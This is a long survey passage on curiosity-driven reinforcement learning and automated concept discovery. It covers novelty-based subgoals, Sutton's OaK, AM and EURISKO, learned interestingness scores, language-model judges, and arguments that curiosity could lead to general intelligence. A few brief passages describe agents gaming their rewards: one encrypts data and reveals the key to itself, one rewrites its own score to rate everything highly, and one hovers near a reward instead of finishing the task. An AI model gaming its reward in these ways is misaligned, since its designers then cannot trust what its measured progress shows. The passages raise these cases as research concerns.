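1. The agent chooses an option it already has and tries to reach its *subgoal*, the condition that makes the option stop. It considers only options that seem likely to succeed from the current state, and picks each one with probability proportional to its utility:

$$U(o) = \alpha \hat{R}_o + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{int}}(s')\big]$$

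The first term is the average task reward the option has collected, multiplied by a constant. The second is the value of exploring from the states $s'$ where the option stops, including both later task reward and later novelty.

2. From the subgoal, the agent explores for task reward plus 0.01 times novelty. A coin-flip network gives each state a novelty score $f(s)$. If the highest score is more than one standard deviation above the running average, the agent treats it as a spike.

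3. The agent compares the most novel state $s_N$ with $M$ dull states $s_B^i$ from around the same time:

$$\Delta_n = f(s_N) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(s_B^i)$$

4. An image-processing tool divides $s_N$ into candidate features, such as a key or a door. The agent replaces one feature at a time with its counterpart from a dull state, which gives an altered image $c_i$, and measures how far the novelty falls:

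$$\Delta_i = f(s_N) - f(c_i)$$

   It keeps the features for which this drop exceeds a threshold.

5. The agent builds a test that compares only those features, which $h$ extracts from an image:

$$g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D\big(h(s_N), h(s)\big) < \xi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

   $D$ measures how different the features look or how far they have moved, and $\xi$ is the largest difference the test allows.

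6. The agent learns a new option that earns a reward of 1 for reaching any state that passes the test, and stops there. It adds the option to its collection and starts again.

Suppose the agent opens a door for the first time, and the novelty score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. If it closes the door in the image, the score drops by 0.6. If it moves a ball back to where it was, the score drops by only 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the test checks the door and ignores the ball.

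This method can miss a feature when several have the same effect. If a room contains two unfamiliar objects and either would have caused the spike alone, replacing one leaves the spike unchanged. For Montezuma's Revenge, Bagaria and colleagues therefore estimate *Shapley values*, which average how much each feature adds over every order in which the features could appear. Whichever of the two objects comes first accounts for the whole spike, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. Calculating these values exactly would take too long for images, so the agent approximates them.

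#### Results in three games

Bagaria and colleagues tested the agent on MiniGrid KeyCorridor, Visual Taxi and Montezuma's Revenge, and gave it only images as input. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to search several rooms, pick up a key and unlock a door. In Visual Taxi, it has to collect a passenger on a 10-by-10 grid and deliver them to one of eight destinations. These two games give a reward only when the whole task is complete.

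They compared the new agent with three others. R2D2 explored by taking some random actions, and a second agent received a coin-flip novelty bonus but learned no options. The third, Pixel Equality, discovered subgoals the same way as the new agent, but its tests required the whole image to match.

The new agent had the best average final score in all three games, over five runs per game. The novelty bonus did better than R2D2, which shows that exploration mattered. Pixel Equality beat the plain novelty bonus only in KeyCorridor, so options helped much less when each one required the agent to recreate an entire image.

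This comparison has a flaw, because an agent that rarely reaches its subgoals also explores less and may find worse subgoals. Bagaria and colleagues therefore gave both option-learning agents the same fixed set of novel states from Montezuma's Revenge and turned off further discovery. Over four runs, the new agent's final score averaged about 1,100 points, while Pixel Equality's averaged zero. This is strong evidence for ignoring irrelevant features, though the new agent's score is far below the 8,152 points that random network distillation reached in 2018 after nearly two billion frames.

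Many of the learned tests also applied outside the situation that produced them. In Montezuma's Revenge, a typical test matched about 71 states. One checked only whether the player was in a certain part of the screen, so it worked in rooms with different layouts and enemies. In KeyCorridor, another detected when the agent had entered the locked room, wherever the key was.

The agent can also avoid learning the same thing repeatedly. In Montezuma's Revenge, it discards a new spike if an existing test recognises a state within a few steps of it. The number of options grew quickly at first, then began to level off at around 200.

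#### What the agent gets rewarded for

The candidate features come from outside tools. For the two simpler games, the tool is software that finds outlines. For Montezuma's Revenge, it is Segment Anything, a model already trained to divide images into objects. These tools tend to pick out visible objects, so the agent would struggle to form an abstraction such as "the enemy moves every third step". In the simpler games, the test compares the pixels of the selected features, so the same door in a very different light might fail it.

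Some of the subgoals are useless. A few depend on moving enemies that the agent can't control, and one requires picking up a key with exactly one life left. The algorithm can't tell from a single example that the number of lives is irrelevant, and it has no step for revising a test later.

The agent is rewarded for novelty and task success, not for the abstraction. The coin-flip network scores the whole image, and a fixed procedure then turns a high score into a test. The agent gets no extra reward when a test works in a hundred rooms, although such a test may lead to more reward if the agent can use it more often. The method therefore doesn't match any of the three proposals exactly. It uses novelty to decide when to form an abstraction, but doesn't measure whether the abstraction is good.

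### Sutton's STOMP progression

Sutton instead starts by asking what kind of skill would help an agent plan. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-step sequence called STOMP (subtask, option, model, planning). The agent sets itself a subtask, learns an option that solves it, learns a model of what the option does, and plans with that model.

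The subtask is to bring about some feature $x_i$ of the state, such as being in a hallway. Earlier methods often ignored the main task at this stage and looked for the shortest route. Sutton and colleagues instead let the option collect the ordinary task reward along the way, and give it a bonus for stopping where the feature is high. The value of stopping in state $s$ is

$$z_i(s) = \hat{v}(s) + (\bar{w}_i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

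Here $\hat{v}(s)$ is the estimated value of the state for the main task, $w_i$ is how much the feature currently adds to that estimate, and $\bar{w}_i$ is one of the highest values that $w_i$ has had. The agent therefore practises reaching a feature as if it were at its most valuable. This makes sense for features that matter only sometimes. For example, a key may have no value until the agent finds a locked door, when it becomes very valuable, and by then the agent already knows how to get one.

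The model of an option $o$ predicts the total reward $r(s,o)$ collected before it stops, and the probability $p(s' \mid s,o)$ of stopping in each state, discounted for the time taken. The planner can then treat options like single actions:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_o \Big[ r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\,V(s') \Big]$$

The first test had two rooms joined by a hallway, with 72 cells in all. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step in an area on the direct route to the hallway gave a reward of −1. A shortest-path option went straight through this area, while the reward-respecting option went around it. Compared with planning with single steps, planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster, but planning with the shortest-path option was slower. When the bonus $\bar{w}_i$ was 100 instead of 1, the hallway was worth so much that the reward-respecting option also took the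 direct route.

In a larger test with four rooms and unreliable movement, reward-respecting options again led to faster planning than three other kinds of options. Planning with single steps ended slightly ahead, but Sutton and colleagues caution that this difference may not be real. They chose the hallway features themselves and ran the four steps one after another. They call the idea of subtasks for reaching features the "most unproved" part of their work.

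### The OaK architecture

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's plan for an agent that carries out the whole sequence by itself. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent in which every part learns continually and each learned weight has its own learning rate, which the agent adjusts from experience. The agent also constructs the features that subtasks start from, which adds a fifth step at the beginning of STOMP. In a lecture at MIT covered by The Tech (2026), Sutton argued that the world is too complex for designers to build the abstractions in advance, so the agent has to discover them while it runs.

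The part of the plan that matters most for rewarding abstractions is the feedback from later steps to earlier ones. Sutton and colleagues suggest that a feature's usefulness in learning and planning should influence which features the agent constructs. This is a version of the third proposal, in which the agent keeps abstractions that prove useful. With a suitable measure of usefulness, the agent would keep "door open" because it helps in many plans, and drop "door open in blue light". But in their 2022 work, they leave this feedback to future research and don't say how to divide the credit for a successful plan among the features that contributed to it.

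Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, their goal is to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning from its own experience on 20 watts of power.

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, is the closest demonstration of the later steps. It presents AgentOWL, an agent that learns options and a model of their effects together. The model consists of short programs that a language model writes, with weights fitted to the agent's experience. These programs predict which goals an option will have achieved when it stops, instead of every step along the way. The agent trains a policy inside this model and uses it to guide exploration in the real environment. The language model also suggests which skills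 might help with a new goal.

AgentOWL eventually mastered more skills than the other agents in three Atari games and a simulated block-stacking task. It could also combine skills in situations it hadn't trained on. When the researchers moved AgentOWL's starting point in Private Eye, its success rate on three familiar goals fell to between 1% and 26%. Once it had an option for getting back to the old starting point, it achieved all three goals every time without further training. In block stacking, it succeeded in all 100 attempts with an arrangement it hadn't practised, while an agent without options succeeded in 73%.

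However, AgentOWL doesn't discover its own abstractions. People chose the goals and ordered them by difficulty in the Atari games, and a language model did so in block stacking. The agent's abstract state is a list of which goals are true. The agent also receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image.

Bagaria and colleagues' agent has roughly the opposite strengths. It builds its own subgoals from images, with help from outside tools, but has no model of what its options do and can't plan with them. None of these systems carries out all five steps of OaK, and a combination of them would still lack the feedback from planning to feature construction. Dai and colleagues' system comes closest to that feedback, but its curator relies on a language model to propose both the concepts and the goals that test them.

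## Deciding which new concepts are interesting

An agent that can form new concepts can form endlessly many, and most are worthless. A *prime*, for example, is a number with exactly two divisors, itself and 1. An agent could just as easily define the numbers that are divisible by 7 and have six letters in their English name. Primes matter throughout number theory, partly because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. No number fits the other definition, because the only numbers with six-letter names are eleven, twelve, twenty, thirty, eighty and ninety, and none of them is divisible by 7. This theorem may be new, but it is the only one the concept leads to, and nobody has a use for it.

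The number of such concepts grows quickly. Suppose an agent starts with ten concepts and one rule, which makes a new concept from any ordered pair, including a concept paired with itself. The agent has 110 concepts after one round, 12,110 after two and about 147 million after three. It needs to score each concept's *interestingness*, or how much the concept deserves further attention. A curator like the one Dai and colleagues built can score a concept by the goals it helps to achieve, but someone exploring mathematics often has no list of goals to test it on.

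### AM and EURISKO

The first well-known attempt used rules written by hand. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) describes a program called AM that started with about a hundred sketchy concepts from set theory and 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. AM used some heuristics to propose what to try next, such as generalising a concept that had proved useful, and others to rate how interesting the results were. Within an hour it had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

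Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains how AM reached the primes. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic defined a new concept for the overlap. AM found that the factors of some numbers form a pair, and defined those numbers as the primes. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting special case. AM used it to add only primes, found a link with the even numbers, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

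Then AM stalled, which Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), blamed on its inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat had planned to solve this by letting the program study heuristics as one more field, but that proved much harder than he expected. AM made new concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language LISP. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), LISP is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept often produced another useful one, while the same kind of change to a useful heuristic almost always produced a useless one.

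His next program, EURISKO, therefore used a language that split each heuristic into dozens of separate parts, so that small changes usually made sense again. It found some new heuristics and designs in areas including number theory, microchips and a game about naval fleets. But whenever it changed its own control program, it introduced bugs. Lenat eventually concluded that neither program could stay creative, and turned to Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge store of general knowledge.

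Haase explained AM differently, arguing that some of its heuristics produced concepts they couldn't build on. The heuristic that led to numbers replaced all lists of the same size with one standard list of identical symbols, and Lenat named these standard lists "Numbers". They had no further structure that the heuristic could recognise, so AM used the heuristic only once. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later complained that nobody had run the follow-up experiments that could have identified why AM succeeded and failed.

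### Learning the score instead of writing it

If Lenat was right, a program must be able to improve both its concepts and its standard for judging which ones are interesting. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a program learn that standard.

They built an environment called FERMAT that turns theory-building into a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the theory so far, stored as a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems with links that record what each was made from. An action applies one of nine rules for making definitions or one of four for making conjectures, or tries to prove or disprove a conjecture with an automatic theorem prover. In outline, five definitions lead from counting to primes:

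1. Repeat "add one" to get addition.
2. Repeat addition to get multiplication.
3. Call $x$ a divisor of $y$ if some number $z$ makes $x \times z = y$.
4. Count the divisors of $y$.
5. Pick out the numbers for which this count is 2.

Each step is simple, but the agent has to choose it from a large number of others that lead nowhere.

An interestingness score $\mathcal{I}(m, S)$ guides these choices. It rates an entity $m$, such as a definition or a conjecture, in the context of the theory $S$. The intrinsic reward for an action is the score of whatever it adds to the theory:

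$$r_{\text{int}} = \mathcal{I}(m_{\text{new}}, S')$$

Here $S'$ is the theory after the addition. A short Python program computes the score and can use facts such as how many steps it took to construct the entity, how many others build on it and how many examples it has. At each turn the agent picks some existing definitions, favoring those with high scores. It then simulates a sample of the actions that use them, scores the results and chooses one action, again favoring high scores.

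The agent never consults an outside standard while it builds a theory, but the researchers need one to decide which scoring program is best. They drew up a list of 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures in number theory, mostly from a textbook based on the training of the US Mathematical Olympiad team. A second list has 67 entries about a finite field, a system of arithmetic that in this case has only 27 elements. The extrinsic reward is 1 whenever the agent produces something on the list, and the best score is the one that leads to the most extrinsic reward:

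$$\mathcal{I}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{I}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_{\text{ext},t}\Big]$$

To find a good score, Tsoukalas and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which they call EvoAbstract:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives some of the best scoring programs so far and writes new ones. Four separate populations of programs help to maintain variety.
2. Each new program guides the agent through 16 attempts to build a theory. Its fitness is the average extrinsic reward.
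3. In every eighth round, the language model also looks for useful pieces of code in the best programs and adds them to a library for later programs to use.

After 64 rounds, the search returns the best program. Without the library, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier algorithm.

#### What the learned scores found

The table shows the average number of list entries the agent found in a 60-second attempt. The five hand-written scores come from HR, a theory-building program from around 2000. Tsoukalas and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for 64 scoring programs without evolving them.

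| Score | Starting from zero and "add one" | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty (HR) | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Comprehensibility, the best HR score | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| All five HR scores, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average program | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best program | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
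| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Scoring concepts by novelty did no better than chance in two of the three settings and only slightly better in the third, because a new definition can easily be pointless. The best hand-written score favoured entities that took few steps to construct. GPT-4o's programs tended to reward depth and connections, which led the agent to increasingly convoluted concepts.

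Evolution clearly helped, especially when starting from basic arithmetic, where the learned scores led to more than twice as many entries as any other score. The library of code did not clearly help, since FunSearch did better in two of the three settings and EvoAbstract's small lead in the third is well within the variation between its four runs.

Starting with zero and "add one", the agent developed addition, multiplication, divisibility and a function that counts divisors. When it started with basic arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes. But it found at most 13% of the 180 entries on average, and few of the listed conjectures. Many later entries depend on primes, but by the time the agent had defined them, its theory was so cluttered that it rarely did anything useful with them. The best scores also rated equality too highly, which produced a lot of empty statements.

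The list is also a narrow test, because the same entries were used both to select a score and to evaluate it. The result shows that a search can find a score that leads to rediscovering known mathematics, but not that the score would be high for a valuable concept missing from the textbook.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

A standard for what is interesting can also come from a language model, which has learned from a vast amount of writing by people about things that interested them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose tasks, because an agent rewarded for learning progress can keep improving at endless trivial variations, such as putting the cutlery in slightly different positions.

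The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a game about gathering and crafting, without its survival challenges. The agent had 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a pickaxe. They added 90 "boring" tasks that repeated these with different numbers, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible tasks. OMNI first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. GPT-3 then receives a list of what the agent can already do and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting. OMNI makes the agent a thousand times less likely to practise the rest.

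| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's judgement (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

These are medians over ten runs, and a task counts as learned once the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time. OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks, though it seldom practised them, presumably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood can usually collect three. Replacing GPT-3's judgements with the correct answers hardly changed the results. But the researchers had themselves chosen the 15 tasks that counted as interesting, and tasks that differ from another only in a number are easy to spot.

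A fixed list of tasks eventually runs out. In a later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes new tasks as code, then compares each with the most similar tasks in an archive to decide whether it is interestingly new.

#### Motif and SENSEI

A language model can also supply a reward for every step. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, did this for NetHack, a dungeon game that describes events in short messages. They had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of messages and say which it preferred. They then trained a reward $r$ to match these preferences, on the assumption that the model prefers message $a$ to message $b$ with probability

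$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If the rewards are 2 and 1, for example, this is 73%. The agent gets less each time a message reappears in an episode, and nothing for messages with a low reward.

An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score. The score-trained agent rushed down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while the agent trained on Motif's reward gained experience and stayed alive longer. With the task reward added, Motif's agent also found the oracle, a character more than five levels down, in about 30% of attempts. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on that task without human demonstrations.

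Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, removed the need for messages. First, Plan2Explore gathers images from the environment. GPT-4 compares pairs of these images, and a network learns a reward from its choices. A Dreamer-type world model then learns to predict this reward, so the agent can judge places it has only imagined. The full reward also includes the disagreement within an ensemble:

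$$r = r_{\text{interest}} + \beta\, r_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The weight $\beta$ is small in dull situations, which sends the agent towards something interesting, and larger once it gets there, which encourages it to try new actions.

In small tasks based on NetHack, SENSEI's agent picked up keys and used them on doors and chests more often than Plan2Explore did. SENSEI's world model also let a new policy learn those tasks faster. On a simulated desk, SENSEI's agent handled most objects more often than Plan2Explore, which mainly stretched the robot's arm.

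Without the disagreement term, the agent carried the key to the chest and hovered there, because GPT-4's judgement made standing next to a chest with a key highly rewarding, while opening the chest ended the episode. GPT-4 could identify a promising situation, but the agent also needed a reward for learning in order to discover what to do in it.

### How well a model's taste matches people's

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of 12 language models with those of 63 people, using problems from school mathematics contests. The average ratings agreed fairly well. But the reasoning models' ratings of interest rose and fell almost exactly with their ratings of difficulty, while in people the two were much less closely related. On problems that language models had written, even the best model's ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.34).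 This matters for exploration, because an agent that keeps inventing things needs a judge that can assess machine-made ones.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, November 2026) tested how well models could predict choices that mathematicians had already made. The main source was Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors mark some theorems as main results. Given one marked and one unmarked theorem, a formula based on features such as the length and depth of the proof picked the marked one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A language model that read only the statement was right 76% of the time, and combining the two gave 81%. Information about how later theorems used the result didn't improve the predictions, so an agent could apply such a formula as soon as it had a proof.

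Definitions were much harder to judge. The same kind of formula picked the marked definition 61% of the time, and the language model 55%, barely better than guessing. Information about later use did best, at 68%. The language model dates from 2024, so a newer one might do better. But it makes sense that definitions are harder, because their value lies in what they make possible later, whereas a theorem already contains much of what makes it interesting. Gangloff suggests that an exploring agent should keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use, much as Sutton proposes for features in OaK.

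### Whether the curiosity is the agent's own

All these systems get their standard of what is interesting from people. Tsoukalas and colleagues took theirs from a textbook, OMNI's researchers decided which 15 tasks mattered, and Motif and SENSEI rely on models that learned from human writing. One could object that such an agent isn't curious, because it only pursues what people already find interesting.

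Some rewards depend less on human taste. Schmidhuber explains interest as compression progress, which depends only on the agent's own data and model. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) describes an agent that is built on a vision-language model and rewarded for its own prediction errors, so nobody has to tell it which observations are interesting. In both cases, people still chose the formula for the reward.

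People didn't choose their own curiosity either. Evolution shaped what attracts a baby's attention, and parents and teachers then direct it. Sancaktar and colleagues cite the philosopher and psychologist Karl Groos, who thought children have a strong drive to watch their elders and copy them in play. The search for a scoring program is a little like evolution because it selects programs by an outside measure. The agent then follows the program's score without access to that measure, much as a child explores without aiming to have descendants.

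This is a good reply to the claim that borrowed curiosity isn't real, since by that test people wouldn't be curious either. But there is still a practical problem when the agent gets beyond the experience its standard came from. An agent scored against the textbook list gets no credit for a concept the list's writers never thought of. Mathematicians can change their standards as they go, because a new definition can change which questions seem worth asking. The scoring programs that Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved stay fixed while the agent builds its theory, as AM's heuristics did.

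Sancaktar and colleagues suggest updating the reward by having the model compare images from the agent's latest exploration. That would extend the standard to new situations, but the same model would still make the comparisons. Letting the agent rewrite its own score is riskier, because the easiest change is to give everything it already does a high score. Choosing which changes to keep would require a test outside the score, such as whether a concept helps to solve later problems.

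## The argument from curiosity to general intelligence

Even if an agent could revise its own standard of what is interesting, it might only become more and more expert in one small field. Several researchers expect more than that. They argue that a drive to keep learning could turn a narrow system into a general one. They put the case in different ways, but most of it fits into four premises and a conclusion:

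1. The agent's world contains enough varied structure to learn.
2. The reward keeps leading the agent to structure it hasn't learned yet.
3. The agent can represent this structure, find it and retain it.
4. What the agent learns helps it with tasks it has never met.
5. Therefore, a narrow system with such a reward becomes general.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

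### Who makes the argument

Schmidhuber (2010) argues that one simple mechanism, a reward for improving one's model of the world, drives both a baby's play and an adult's creative work. In his account, a baby with no urgent needs still experiments with its eyes, fingers and tongue. It soon loses interest in what it understands and in what it can't make sense of, and keeps looking for regularities that are new but easy to learn. Each skill makes more complex ones possible, and the child may eventually become a physicist who discovers a law of nature, or an artist or comedian. Csaky (2026) proposes a similar research plan in *Artificial Agency Program*, in which agents seek learning progress and have to divide a limited budget among observing, acting and thinking.

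Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggest more broadly, in *Reward is enough*, that an agent could acquire general intelligence by maximising a single reward in a single, sufficiently complex world. Their example is an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent tools or build a company. If so, general intelligence depends mostly on the complexity of the world and little on the choice of reward. This supports the case for curiosity but also makes curiosity look unnecessary, because an agent rewarded for pebbles already has a reason to study the tides.

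TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that this claim is almost too vague to mean anything and rests on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. A journal reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputes that a single-number reward can produce general intelligence. Silver and colleagues call their idea a conjecture and don't guarantee how much experience such an agent would need.

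In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes automating the invention of general intelligence with algorithms that design the learner's architecture, design its learning rule, and generate the worlds it learns in. He considers generating the worlds the hardest part. For that part, he would have an algorithm keep producing new challenges and solutions without aiming at general intelligence, which he expects to emerge as the solution to some of the challenges.

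Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a superhuman system must be able to make discoveries indefinitely. It doesn't follow that every system with this ability will become general.

### A world with enough to learn

The real world seems to satisfy the first premise easily. Schmidhuber notes that it is full of regularities, since every photon behaves the same way and gravity works on Jupiter as it does on Mars. Silver and colleagues add that there is far more to know about the world than any agent can hold. Someone born in the Arctic needs to know about ice and polar bears, and someone born in Africa about savannah and lions, so neither can rely on built-in knowledge.

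But most curious agents live in worlds that people have built, which eventually run out of new things to learn. An agent called AdA trained in a 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, but Hughes and colleagues report that its behaviour became less surprising after about a month of training. They blame both the size of the agent's network and the limited richness of the tasks, which can be variations on a few themes even when there are billions of them.

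Clune and his colleagues built POET, a system that generates new challenges as its agents improve. A simulated robot first learns to cross an easy obstacle course. POET then makes altered copies of the course, with rougher ground, wider gaps or taller stumps, and discards those that are too easy or too hard for the current robots. The robot that does best on a new course starts training there. Robots can also move between courses, so one that learned a useful movement elsewhere can replace one that is stuck.

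Yet POET could never produce a door, a lake or a game of chess, because it describes every course by a few numbers for bumps, gaps and stumps. Clune proposes letting a neural network generate the worlds, which in principle could produce any world. In early experiments, such a network made artificial training images for recognising handwritten digits, and a second network learned from them four times faster than from real images. This shows that a machine can generate useful training data for a known task, which is much easier than generating a rich world.

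### A curious chess program

Suppose a program plays chess against itself and its only reward is compression progress. A short program containing the rules could work out the result of any position by trying every continuation, so a compressor with unlimited time would earn nearly all of its reward for discovering the rules. No real computer can search that far. A real program would therefore keep earning rewards for shortcuts, such as recognising which endings are drawn or when a sacrifice will succeed, and it might never run out of shortcuts to find.

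But all of this structure concerns chess. Suppose the reward is signed progress on a hidden test set, where the model predicts whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. The model needs $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits to record each result if it knows nothing, and none if it is perfect. Signed progress can't exceed the reducible error, so with a million test positions the program can earn at most about 1.58 million bits in total. Learning French wouldn't reduce this error, so the program would earn nothing for it.

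Removing the test set wouldn't make the program broader. It observes only chess positions and can make only legal moves, so no sequence of actions can lead it to a French book. The pebble collector can learn about tides because it can go to the beach. If the chess program could send messages and buy computers, it might have good reason to learn about people and money, even if its reward depended only on chess.

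Hughes and colleagues similarly consider AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, open-ended but narrow. They call its training open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. But they argue that such self-play alone can't lead to discoveries that combine insights from different fields. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi. The learning method carried over between games, but the abilities AlphaZero acquired were different for each one.

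A program rewarded for compression progress gets no extra reward for storing what it learns from chess in a general form, even if chess can teach general ideas, such as accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. If a description in terms of knights and pawns takes fewer bits than one in terms of losses and gains, the program earns more reward for the chess-specific description, which is useless outside chess.

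### Whether the reward keeps up

In a rich world, the second premise becomes the harder one. Its best support is that learning progress and compression progress both pay nothing for noise and nothing for what the agent already knows. Hughes and colleagues offer a precise definition of what a good reward would have to track. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be an observer's error in predicting the $T$th thing a system produces, after studying the first $t$. The system is *open-ended* for this observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

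$$\text{novel:}\quad \text{for all } t < T \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{learnable:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \text{ whenever } t < t' < T$$

The first condition means an observer who stops studying will always face something harder to predict later. The second means more study always helps. A television showing static fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned the static's distribution, nothing harder follows. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because the old channels give no information about the next one.

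Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse can't learn from a system's aircraft designs, and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want discoveries that people can use. But a curious agent is usually its own observer, and its discoveries may be worthless to everyone else. In an extreme case, an agent encrypts data and then reveals the key to itself.

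A hidden test set prevents this kind of cheating, but the reward then runs out unless the designers keep adding new material. If they do, they are finding the new structure that the agent was supposed to find. None of the proponents has shown how to prevent the cheating without relying on people to extend the reward.

### PowerPlay and the problem of forgetting

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a system that invents its own tests. It keeps a list of tasks it can solve and searches for the simplest one it can't solve yet. Let $s_{i-1}$ be the current solver and $T_1, \dots, T_{i-1}$ the tasks so far. The system looks for a new task $T_i$ together with a modified solver $s_i$, and accepts the pair only if it can show three things:

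1. The old solver $s_{i-1}$ can't solve $T_i$.
2. The new solver $s_i$ can.
3. The new solver can still solve every earlier task.

Then the search for a new task starts again. Suppose the solver can add one-digit numbers. "Add 3 and 4" doesn't qualify as a new task, but "add 17 and 5" does if the solver gets it wrong. Once the solver has learned to carry digits, most other sums stop qualifying and the search has to move beyond addition. A task can also include a time limit, so solving an old problem faster counts as progress. The system learns a new skill or speeds up an old one, depending on which it can find and check sooner.

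Learning new things can destroy old knowledge. This is an important objection to the third premise, and the third condition addresses it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person reading harder and harder Wikipedia articles. Once the reader has forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder to understand, and further reading no longer helps.

PowerPlay can't forget a task on its list, but guaranteeing this can take many tests. If every accepted solver has to pass every test so far, the first 1,000 tasks require $1 + 2 + \dots + 1{,}000 = 500{,}500$ tests, not counting those run on solvers that fail. If the system tracks which parts of the solver each task uses, it can retest only the tasks that a change affects. If every change affects only ten earlier tasks, about 11,000 tests are enough. Schmidhuber expects the system to favor such changes, because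 it can check them faster. In early experiments with small neural networks, the solver did divide itself into modules and often reused code from earlier skills.

The guarantee also doesn't protect abilities that the solver has but has never tested, and it doesn't exclude pointless tasks. "When you see 4817, answer 29" is new to a solver that doesn't know it, easy to add to a table, and compatible with everything else the solver has learned. Schmidhuber expects a solver with limited capacity to run out of easy tasks soon, partly because it will generalise to many tasks it has never tried. That is plausible for sums, but a solver can't generalise to arbitrary facts, so it could fill its memory with them without becoming more general.

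### The cost of search

The agent also has to find the structure. Finding one particular 300-bit program by trial and error can take $2^{300}$ attempts. As in the corridor with 20 junctions, rewards along the way would make the search far shorter. Learning progress can provide those rewards if each piece of the program improves the model by itself, but it doesn't help if only the complete program does.

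Clune argues that the intermediate steps to a great invention are rarely predictable. Engineers trying to heat food faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came out of research on radar. This is a good reason to explore widely instead of aiming straight for an ambitious goal. But an agent that explores widely also spends time on all the steps that lead to nothing useful.

More computing power may help. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher investment and 3 for better algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down. Ten years at this rate would give a factor of 10 billion, or about $2^{33}$. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs a blind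 search must try, so this growth would let it find programs only about 33 bits longer. Faster computers therefore help much more if the agent already has good guidance about where to search.

### Evolution as a precedent

Clune also points out that evolution has already produced general intelligence, without foresight or a goal. It began with simple replicators, and new species kept creating opportunities for others. Gazelles made cheetahs possible, and cheetahs provided a home for microbes. Clune calls this an existence proof and the only approach that is certain to work.

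Evolution is a weaker precedent for curiosity than for Clune's broader plan, because it selected organisms for reproducing, not for learning. Clune doubts that a reward for novelty alone could repeat evolution's success, because organisms in the same niche also compete, and faster cheetahs replace slower ones. He calls the computation that evolution needed unfathomable. He thinks researchers may be able to identify what made evolution so productive and reproduce it with far less computation, but he admits that they don't yet know all the ingredients.

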